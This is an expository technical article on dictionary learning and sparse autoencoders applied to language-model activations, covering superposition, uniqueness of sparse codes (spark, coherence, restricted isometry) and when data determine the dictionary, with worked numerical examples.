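# Dictionary Learning and Sparse Feature Recovery in Neural Network Representations

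## Activations as sums of a few directions

Dictionary learning methods describe each item in a dataset as a sum of a few elements from a larger set, which is learned from the data. The methods come from neuroscience and signal processing, where the data were mostly images and sounds. In the 2020s, researchers began applying them to the internal states of neural networks, mainly language models, hoping that each learned element would represent something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or a type of programming error.

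The data here are activation vectors. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model has one such list at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a small language model in which the list has 512 entries. Researchers usually take the vectors from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, or from the MLP layers, where each entry is the output of one neuron.

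### Neurons, directions and superposition

Activation vectors are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

An alternative is to look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept by a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the concept's strength is roughly how far the vector extends in that direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every concept is represented this way, from a weak version, in which only some are. They find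 good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one. Under the hypothesis, a feature can still be a complicated function of the input, such as whether a text is in Arabic, as long as the activation vector is a sum of the feature directions weighted by the features' strengths.

If features are directions, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a very small network. The network compresses a list of feature strengths f into a shorter list h = Wf, then estimates the original strengths as ReLU(Wᵀh + c), where ReLU replaces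 negative numbers with zero and c is a learned offset. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features it stored depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

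In the pentagon arrangement, five features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, its arrow has an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s. If two features that are not neighbours are active together at strength 1, their arrows add up to about 0.62 times the arrow of the feature between them. The sum therefore has an overlap of 0.62 with the absent feature and only 0.19 with each of the two present ones. No calculation on this vector alone can distinguish "two features at strength 1" from "one feature at strength 0.62", and here the simpler description is wrong. The scheme works only because sparse features are seldom active together.

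Later studies of toy models describe the same trade-off. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where all features matter equally, the represented features can stay at right angles if there are no more of them than dimensions; beyond that, they have to overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures the overlaps by the off-diagonal entries of the matrix WᵀW, which grow as compression increases.

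It is a hypothesis that large language models do this too, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

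### The sparse linear model

Put together, the two hypotheses give a model of the data:

x = Dz + b

The activation vector x has d entries. The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and each column is an atom, a direction usually scaled to length 1. The code z holds one coefficient per atom, and b is a constant offset. The support of the code is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and the sparsity level, written k or L0, is the size of that set. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions (m > d) is overcomplete. Real activation vectors fit the equation only approximately, leaving an error term.

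A small example has two dimensions, three atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the offset b = (1, 1). Subtracting the offset from the activation vector x = (4, 5) leaves (3, 4), and subtracting it from x = (4, 6) leaves (3, 5). Each activation vector has several codes, and the table lists two for each.

| x − b | Code z | Support | Sparsity level | Sum of coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
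| (3, 4) | (0, 0, 5) | a₃ | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4, 0) | a₁, a₂ | 2 | 7 |
| (3, 5) | (0, 1, 5) | a₂, a₃ | 2 | 6 |
| (3, 5) | (3, 5, 0) | a₁, a₂ | 2 | 8 |

An overcomplete dictionary always leaves this freedom because there are more unknown coefficients than equations, in this case three and two. A preference for few atoms determines the code for the first vector but not for the second, since both of its codes use two atoms. Choosing between them requires a further preference, such as one for a small sum of coefficients. The dictionary D was given here, but in dictionary learning it is also unknown, and only the vectors x are available.

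### The plain sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for finding D and z in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the centred activation vector by a matrix W, adds an offset c and sets negative results to zero. The decoder is the sparse linear model itself, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each hidden unit is a latent. It has an encoder direction (its row of W), an atom (its column of D) and an activation (its entry in z). Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise, averaged over a great many activation vectors, the loss

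‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, penalises differences between the input and its reconstruction. With this term alone, an autoencoder with two latents per dimension, one for the positive and one for the negative part of each entry, could copy every vector perfectly without explaining anything. The second term, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it pushes most of them to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The L1 penalty is a substitute for penalising the number of active atoms directly. That number changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used for training.

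The penalty shrinks coefficients below their correct values. Suppose the code for (3, 4) uses only a₃, with coefficient c₃. The loss is then (5 − c₃)² + λc₃, which is smallest at c₃ = 5 − λ/2 instead of the correct value, 5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give this shrinkage as one reason to replace the penalty with a fixed number of active latents. Several later designs replace it in other ways. The penalty can also be reduced without making the code sparser, because doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient halves its penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Training usually prevents this by holding the atoms at length 1.

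The encoder is also a compromise, because an SAE computes the code in one pass, while older methods search for the best code for each data point separately. If each encoder direction in the example above equals its atom, as in the autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues, the input (3, 4) gives the three latents values of 3, 4 and 5, although a₃ alone accounts for the vector. Offsets of −4 on the first two latents set them to zero and give the right code. But with those offsets, an input of 3a₁ gives 0 on the first latent and 1.8 on the third, when only the first should be active. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder directions differ from the atoms, and found that latents with similar atoms learned encoder directions tilted away from each other, which reduces this kind of error.

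They accepted the SAE, a weaker method, partly because it can train on billions of vectors. They were also concerned that a stronger search might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot read, since its layers, like the SAE, work in single passes.

### Three measures

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Explained variance measures how closely reconstructions match the data. It is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares two sets of components. It is the average similarity between matched components, using the one-to-one matching that makes this average highest. The similarity is a correlation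 for codes and usually the cosine for atoms.

A two-atom example shows that MCC and explained variance can disagree. Suppose a network has two features, along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one is active at a time, with strength 5. The activation vectors are then (5, 0) and (3, 4). If an autoencoder learns the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best pairing with the true directions gives cosines of 1 and 0.8, so the MCC is 0.9 and the second atom is off by 37 degrees. Yet the learned atoms reconstruct both vectors exactly, one as 5 times the first atom and the other as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Explained variance is therefore 100%, the same as for the true directions.

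Only the sparsity penalty distinguishes the two dictionaries. With λ = 1 and the best code for each vector, the true directions give coefficients of 4.5 and an explained variance of 95%. The learned directions need two active atoms for the second vector, and the penalty shrinks both coefficients slightly, so explained variance falls to 92.5%. Their total loss is also higher, at 11.25 compared with 9.5 for the true directions. Here the preference for sparse codes leads to the right answer, unlike in the pentagon example.

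MCC compares a learned dictionary with a reference set of features. In a toy model, the reference can be the true features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so researchers can compute MCC only between two learned dictionaries, which measures whether they are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct.

### From image patches to GPT-4

Modern sparse coding goes back to the question of why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, localised edges at particular angles. In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* that describing natural images with few active elements can account for these properties. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), dealt with the case of more code elements than input dimensions. Signal processing researchers developed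 the algorithms, including K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006. K-SVD alternates between finding sparse codes for the current dictionary and updating the atoms one by one to fit the data better. It is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary overall.

Researchers extended this idea to language with word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses (the garment, the drawn match) would have as separate words, with weights proportional to how often each sense occurs. Because a single vector can be split into such a sum in infinitely many ways, they decomposed all the words at once with a shared dictionary of about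 2,000 atoms, far fewer than the number of words. An atom for clothing must then help represent "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", and this reuse determines the atom's direction. Much of the later theory concerns how much reuse, and in what combinations, is enough to determine the atoms.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, whose vectors depend on context. The work that made the method popular followed in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two Pythia models, then had a language model describe each latent and predict its activations from the description. The latents scored higher on this test than individual neurons and older decompositions such as principal component analysis, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Bricken and colleagues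 learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms from 8 billion activation vectors of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% were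 dead. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

These papers mostly use "features" both for the learned latents and for whatever the network itself represents. Cunningham and colleagues use separate notation for the two, and aim for the dictionary to contain, for every feature of the network, an atom that points in nearly the same direction. None of the results above tests this. Accurate reconstruction from few active latents is not enough to establish it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input would reconstruct perfectly and have no structure. Readable latents are not enough either. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, its latents got a higher median score on the automated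 interpretability test than those from the trained model, largely because many of them responded to a single token, although inspection by hand favoured the trained model.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three (any function of the input, a property humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron) and leaned towards the third without committing to it. They were more confident that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" is a mixture of features. A dictionary of mixtures can rebuild the same activation vectors, so reconstruction alone does not show that the learned atoms are the network's features.

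## When a known dictionary gives only one sparse code

Uniqueness of sparse decompositions is easier to study when the atoms are known. The task is then to find the code z with the fewest active atoms among those satisfying Dz = x. Here x is the activation vector after subtracting the offset b, and all atoms have length 1. If several codes tie for the fewest active atoms, or if a false code is sparser than the true one, even a perfect dictionary is not enough to identify the active features.

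### Three codes for one vector

Suppose the atoms are a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and the vector is x = (2, 1). No single atom is a multiple of x, but x is a linear combination of any two of them.

| Active atoms | Code z | L1 cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁, a₂ | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| a₁, a₃ | (1, 0, 1.41) | 2.41 |
| a₂, a₃ | (0, −1, 2.83) | 3.83 |

Three codes for x tie for the fewest atoms, and an L1 penalty selects the one that uses a₁ and a₃. Every code for x, including those that use all three atoms, has the form (2 − t, 1 − t, 1.41t) for some number t. The L1 norm is smallest at t = 1, which gives the code in the second row of the table.

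An autoencoder with a ReLU can only produce non-negative coefficients. This excludes the third code but leaves the other two, so the choice between them still depends on the L1 penalty. If a network had formed x as 2a₁ + a₂, the penalty would select the wrong code.

### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when multiplied by some nonzero coefficients. In the example, the spark is 3, because a₁ + a₂ − √2a₃ = 0 and no two of the atoms are parallel.

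A code with k active atoms is the unique sparsest code for its vector if k is less than half the spark of the dictionary D. To see why, suppose two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, give the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, and D maps it to zero, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark is greater than 2k. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) also shows the converse. If 2k or fewer atoms are dependent, some weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of that equation gives two different codes for one vector, each with at most k active atoms.

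With a spark of 3, only a code with a single active atom is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest code, which is why (2, 1) could have three codes. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions also has a spark of 3. Two of its features active together gave the same vector as one weaker feature between them, so the sparsest code was unique but did not match the features that were active.

The spark is at most d + 1, since any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1 (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). In 768 dimensions its spark would be 769, and every code with up to 384 active atoms would be the sparsest for its vector.

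The spark accounts only for exact linear dependence, which limits its usefulness. Two atoms a hundredth of a degree apart are still linearly independent, but a tiny error in x could make one look like the other.

The spark condition can also be stricter than necessary for non-negative codes. A dictionary that contains an atom and its opposite has a spark of 2, so the theorem does not cover even one-atom codes, because 1 times the atom equals −1 times its opposite. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out this conflict. Two different non-negative codes with k atoms each can produce the same vector only if some linear dependency among the atoms has at most k positive and at most k negative coefficients.

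### Why the search is hard

One way to find the sparsest code is to try each atom alone, then every pair, and so on, but 4,096 atoms form more than 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Some dictionaries allow a faster method. If the atoms are all at right angles, for example, each coefficient is the inner product of x with the atom. But the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

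Davis (1994) and Natarajan (1995) proved this, as Tropp notes in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Sparse Approximation*, using a puzzle called exact cover by three sets. Given 3q objects and a list of triples, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every object exactly once. To turn it into sparse coding, let each triple be an atom with equal entries for its three objects and zeros elsewhere, and let every entry of x be 1. Each atom covers three entries, so any code needs at least q active atoms. If a code has exactly q, its triples cannot overlap, so they form an exact cover. A method that always found the sparsest code would therefore always solve the puzzle.

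The proof allows any dictionary, however awkward. It does not rule out fast methods for dictionaries whose atoms are sufficiently different from each other.

### Two faster methods

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the code one atom at a time. In each round it adds the atom whose inner product with the residual, the part of x that the chosen atoms do not yet explain, is largest in absolute value. It then recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares and subtracts the resulting reconstruction from x to get the new residual. It stops once the residual is small enough. Choosing k atoms takes roughly k times as much computation as one pass through an SAE's encoder.

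For x = (2, 1), the inner products with the three atoms are 2, 1 and 2.12, so OMP starts with a₃ and leaves a residual of (0.5, −0.5). The inner products with a₁ and a₂ are now 0.5 and −0.5, which tie in absolute value. Choosing a₁ gives the code with the lowest L1 norm, while choosing a₂ gives the one with a negative coefficient. A version of OMP restricted to positive inner products would choose a₁.

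Basis pursuit selects the code with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients) among all codes that reproduce x exactly. This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it without trying different sets of atoms.

*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gave a single condition under which the sparsest code is unique and both OMP and basis pursuit find it. Each atom outside that code has a closest approximation by a combination of the atoms in it, and the condition is that the absolute coefficients add up to less than 1 in every one of these combinations. In the example, a₃ equals 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂. The coefficients add up to 1.41, so the condition fails for a₁ and a₂, and both methods do bring in a₃. For OMP the condition is also close to necessary. If it fails for some set of k atoms, and all codes with k atoms are unique, then OMP fails to find the sparsest code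 for some of the vectors built from that set.

### Coherence and the Welch bound

Tropp's condition depends on which atoms are active, and these are exactly what one does not know. Coherence gives a cruder condition that depends only on the dictionary. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It takes about m²d operations to compute, as *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ1/ℓ0-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) notes, which is easy for a few thousand atoms. The guarantee is that if x has a code with

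k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

active atoms, this code is the only sparsest one, and both OMP and basis pursuit find it.

Uniqueness follows from a bound on the spark. If p atoms are linearly dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero. Let c be the coefficient with the largest absolute value. In the inner product of the sum with c's atom, that atom contributes |c| in absolute value, and each of the other p − 1 contributes at most μ|c|. The total can only be zero if (p − 1)μ is at least 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ.

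Bruckstein and colleagues use a similar counting argument for OMP. Let c now be the largest coefficient of the true code in absolute value. The inner product of x with the corresponding atom is at least |c|(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, while its inner product with any inactive atom is at most |c|kμ. Under the guarantee's condition, the first bound is larger, so OMP chooses an active atom. The new residual is a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies in each round. For basis pursuit, they show that any change to the code that leaves Dz the same must have more than half of its L1 norm on inactive atoms, and therefore increases the code's L1 norm.

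An overcomplete dictionary cannot have a coherence of zero. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The bound comes from the m × m matrix of inner products between atoms. This matrix has ones on its diagonal and rank at most d, so its squared entries sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m, so the other m(m − 1) squared entries must sum to at least m²/d − m. Each of these is at most μ², and solving for μ gives the bound.

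For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.0325. The guarantee then requires k to be below 15.9, so it covers at most 15 active atoms. Autoencoders of this size use more. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained theirs with 40 active atoms on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 4,096 latents at seven sparsity levels from 15 to 45, on synthetic data. Covering 40 active atoms would require a coherence below 1/79. A dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions can only achieve this in more than about 6,200 dimensions.

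Even 15 is a best case, because only dictionaries in which all pairs of atoms overlap equally can reach the Welch bound. Trained dictionaries are probably far from it. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many pairs of nearly opposite atoms in trained dictionaries. An autoencoder without negative coefficients needs two such atoms to represent both directions along one line. One such pair pushes the coherence close to 1 and reduces the guarantee to a single active atom. For non-negative codes, the coherence guarantee overstates the problem, as with the exact opposites above.

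Coherence is also a crude measure because it depends only on the pair of atoms that overlap most. Tropp introduced the cumulative coherence μ₁(k), the largest total overlap between one atom and k others, and showed that both methods succeed if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. In his example, an infinite sequence of atoms, the overlap between two atoms shrinks by a factor of five with each step between them. The ordinary coherence is 0.2, which guarantees recovery of at most two active atoms, while the cumulative coherence guarantees recovery of any finite number. But with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, even cumulative coherence cannot guarantee recovery of 16 active atoms, because Lu's Welch bound for cumulative coherence shows that the sum at k = 16 is at least 31 × 0.0325, or just over 1.

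All these guarantees hold for the worst set of atoms, and typical sets are much easier. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for codes with one active atom. Its spark was 101, so codes with up to 50 active atoms were unique. In 100 trials at each sparsity level, both methods recovered the sparsest code with up to 26 active atoms. A k of 40 in 768 dimensions is therefore not by itself evidence that the codes are ambiguous. However, the test chose active atoms at random. Features in a network may tend to occur together with features that have similar directions, which would make their codes harder to recover.

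### Codes from noisy vectors

The guarantees so far leave out the error term of the sparse linear model. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, explain that sparse codes are in general unstable under noise, but can be stable if they are sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable. Suppose x = Dz + e, where the error e has length at most ε. Several codes may fit x to within ε, so guarantees for this case limit how far a recovered code can be from z.

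Bruckstein and colleagues collect the main results. If k < ½(1 + 1/μ), the sparsest code that fits x to within ε has a squared distance from z of at most

4ε² / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this bound is 5.7ε² for 5 active atoms and about 71ε² for 15, so the guarantee becomes very weak well before it stops applying.

The noisy version of basis pursuit minimises the L1 norm among codes that reconstruct the input to within ε. For a suitable λ, this is the same as minimising the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm, which is the plain SAE's loss with the dictionary held fixed. The guarantee covers half as many atoms as in the noiseless case, k < ¼(1 + 1/μ), or at most 7 at this size.

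OMP is guaranteed to find the right set of atoms only if the smallest nonzero coefficient is large compared with the noise. With 10 active atoms, that coefficient would have to be more than five times ε. Even if all ten coefficients were equal, the squared error would then have to be below 1% of the squared length of x. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, where all inputs had length 1, a standard autoencoder left a mean squared error of 0.166, or about 17%.

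### The restricted isometry property

Coherence arguments add up overlaps between pairs of atoms as if they all pointed the same way. The restricted isometry property deals with whole sets of atoms, in which overlaps can partly cancel. A dictionary satisfies it at level k with constant δₖ if

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most k active atoms. A small δₖ means that any k atoms behave almost as if they were at right angles. If the constant for 2k atoms, δ₂ₖ, is below 1, D cannot map the difference between two codes with k atoms to zero, so these codes are unique.

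A smaller constant also makes the code easy to find. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, cite the result that basis pursuit recovers every code with up to k atoms if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. Under the same condition, *Greedy Signal Recovery Review* (2008) bounds the error in a code recovered from noisy data by a constant times ‖z − zₖ‖₁/√k + ε, where zₖ keeps only the k largest coefficients of z. The bound also applies when the true code has many small coefficients besides the large ones, which is more realistic than exact sparsity.

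Random dictionaries are very likely to satisfy the property if they have enough dimensions. The number needed grows roughly as k log(m/k), which for large k is far smaller than the k² needed in coherence arguments, but at the size of these autoencoders the constants matter. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the largest value of ‖Dz‖²/‖z‖² is near (1 + √(80/768))² ≈ 1.75, by random matrix theory. So δ₈₀ is at least about 0.75, and the condition for 40 active atoms fails. By the same estimate, it fails from about 14 active atoms onwards, so the theorem covers no more active atoms than the coherence bound does in its best case.

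The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so basis pursuit may still succeed when it does not hold. Tillmann and Pfetsch also give the exact requirement, called the nullspace property. For every nonzero vector that D maps to zero, the k largest absolute values of its entries must add up to less than half the sum of all the absolute values.

Neither property is easy to verify for a given dictionary. A single bad set of atoms refutes the restricted isometry property, but confirming it at level 80 by brute force would mean checking more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the best constants for both properties is NP-hard, as is computing the spark. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) connects testing for the restricted isometry property to computing the spark. It scales the dictionary down so that the upper inequality always holds, and sets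 δ so close to 1 that the lower one fails only if some k atoms are linearly dependent. A test for the restricted isometry property would then also determine whether the spark is at most k.

Nelson and colleagues avoid the full check by looking only at combinations of atoms that occur in the data. They also ran OMP at k = 40 on dictionaries from separate training runs. On synthetic data built from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with negative coefficients allowed, the sets of active atoms overlapped by 91% between runs (shared atoms as a fraction of all atoms active in either run). On Pythia-160M activations, they overlapped by 40%. The learned dictionaries also matched less closely on the real activations, which must explain some of the drop, so the drop does not measure the ambiguity of the codes alone.

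## When the data determine the dictionary

In dictionary learning, both the dictionary D and the codes z are unknown. If the codes did not have to be sparse, the vectors would not determine D, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM and the codes M⁻¹z give the same vectors. D is identifiable if no other dictionary of the same size, apart from trivial variants of D, can reproduce the vectors with at most k active atoms each.

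Reordering the atoms along with their coefficients doesn't change the data they reconstruct. Neither does doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficients, or reversing its direction and the signs of its coefficients. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, say that a dataset has a unique sparse coding if all its codings with k active atoms differ only in these ways. If all m atoms must have length 1, there are still m! × 2ᵐ equivalent dictionaries. Requiring non-negative coefficients removes the choice of signs, but the atoms can still be reordered.

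### Recovery and consistency

The classical theorems assume that a true dictionary produced the data and show that every solution matches it, a property called recovery. Nobody can check recovery on a real network, so Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for autoencoders as consistency, meaning that independent training runs should give nearly the same atoms and codes.

Consistency across runs is necessary for recovery. If every run found atoms within 5 degrees of the true ones, matched atoms from two runs would be within 10 degrees of each other. A larger disagreement therefore means that at least one run found an atom more than 5 degrees from the true one.

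Getting the same dictionary on every run is not sufficient to show that it is correct, because a method can produce the same error every time. Principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run (unless two components explain equal variance), but those directions are always at right angles, so it cannot return both of two features that lie 53 degrees apart.

### Where planes cross

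A small example shows how data can determine the dictionary. If three atoms a₁, a₂ and a₃ are linearly independent in three dimensions, and each code has two active atoms, then every activation vector lies in one of three planes, each spanned by two of the atoms. The two planes that contain a₁ intersect in the line along a₁. The other atoms' directions can be found in the same way, so the planes determine the dictionary.

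We still need to show that a competing dictionary must have the same planes. Suppose four of the vectors lie in the plane of a₁ and a₂, no two of them parallel. The competing dictionary also has three atoms and therefore three planes, so at least two of the four vectors share one of its planes. Two non-parallel vectors span only one plane, so this must be the plane of a₁ and a₂. If each of the three planes contains four such vectors, twelve in all, the competing dictionary has the same three planes and hence the same atoms.

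Hillar and Sommer prove the general case in the same way. There are C(m, k) ways to choose k atoms out of m, so if k × C(m, k) vectors share a support, at least k of them also share a support in the competing code. As long as any k of the vectors are linearly independent, these k span the subspace of the true support, so the atoms in the competing support must span it too. Two subspaces whose supports differ in one atom intersect in the span of their k − 1 shared atoms, and repeating this step eventually isolates the span of each single atom.

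The crossing step requires the dictionary's spark to exceed 2k. A vector in both subspaces then has only one k-sparse code, which can use only the atoms the subspaces share.

Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, constructed nine vectors, three in each plane, that fit two different dictionaries. This disproved a published theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. Nine vectors can still determine the dictionary if four lie in one plane, three in another and two in the last. Three other planes can contain at most three of the four vectors, so any alternative set of three planes must include the plane with four. Its other two planes can cover the next three vectors only if one of them is the plane containing those three, and the final two vectors determine the last plane. The counterexample also needs a special alignment, which randomly placed vectors almost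 never have.

### Which supports must occur

For data with random coefficients, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 vectors from every possible support. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, that is more than 10⁹⁸ vectors, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion.

Most of these supports are unnecessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require only that the supports containing any given atom have no other atom in common, and that each atom belong to the same number of supports. One of their constructions arranges the atoms in a square grid and uses the rows and columns as supports, so each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. For 4,096 atoms, this gives 128 supports of 64 atoms each.

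Supports have to be diverse enough to separate the atoms, which matters more than the number of combinations. If a₁ never occurs without a₂, no intersection of supports isolates a₁. Nelson and colleagues' theorem likewise assumes that, for any given atom, two inputs can share that atom and no other.

The coefficients must also vary. Data vectors that share a support of k atoms must span k dimensions, which they can't do if the atoms always appear in the same proportions.

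Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also tolerates noise, which makes it more useful in practice. The error in the recovered atoms grows at most in proportion to the error in the fit, as long as the fit error is small enough. Suppose two atoms at right angles are active one at a time with strength 1. If every vector is reconstructed to within a distance ε below 0.71, each learned atom is within ε of a true one after rescaling. At 0.71 the guarantee fails, because a single atom halfway between the two can reconstruct both vectors to within that distance.

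The theorem also covers dictionaries with more atoms than the true one. If each atom belongs to r supports, every extra atom reduces the number of true atoms guaranteed to be recovered by at most r − 1. In the grid r is 2, so a dictionary with 100 extra atoms contains at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true ones. If the supports are runs of 40 neighbouring atoms on a ring, r is 40, and the guarantee falls to 196. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical dictionary could recover many more.

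Fewer supports are needed, but the number of vectors is still a problem. Each support must have more than (k − 1) × C(m, k) vectors, because a competing code could spread them over any of its own supports. The number becomes manageable if k is a small constant or if competing codes use few supports. In Garfinkle and Hillar's small simulations, a fraction of the theoretical number was almost always enough. They leave open which of their conditions are necessary.

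### Complete dictionaries and random codes

Far fewer vectors suffice if the dictionary is complete, meaning that its atoms form a basis of the space. Cohen and Gillis prove that such a dictionary is unique given a number of vectors proportional to m, if a fixed share of coefficients is zero and the vectors are well spread over the subspaces that m − 1 atoms span.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assume random codes in which each coefficient is independently nonzero with the same small probability, and the nonzero values are distributed symmetrically around zero. About m log m vectors then make a dictionary of m atoms unique with high probability. When each vector has only about one active atom, it takes that many just for every atom to appear at least once.

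Their proof uses one atom's coefficients across the whole dataset, which form a row of the code matrix. Suppose every atom is active in 5% of 10,000 vectors. Each row then has about 500 nonzero entries, while a combination of two rows has about 975, because it is nonzero wherever either atom is active. The true rows are therefore the sparsest combinations. Because a complete dictionary is invertible, the rows of the code matrix have exactly the same linear combinations as the rows of the known data matrix.

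The same paper turns this into an algorithm, ER-SpUD, which looks for sparse combinations of the data rows by minimising L1 norms. It provably works with about m² log² m vectors when each has at most roughly √m active atoms. The approach does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries, because the data matrix then has fewer rows than the code matrix, and the true code rows are generally not combinations of the data rows.

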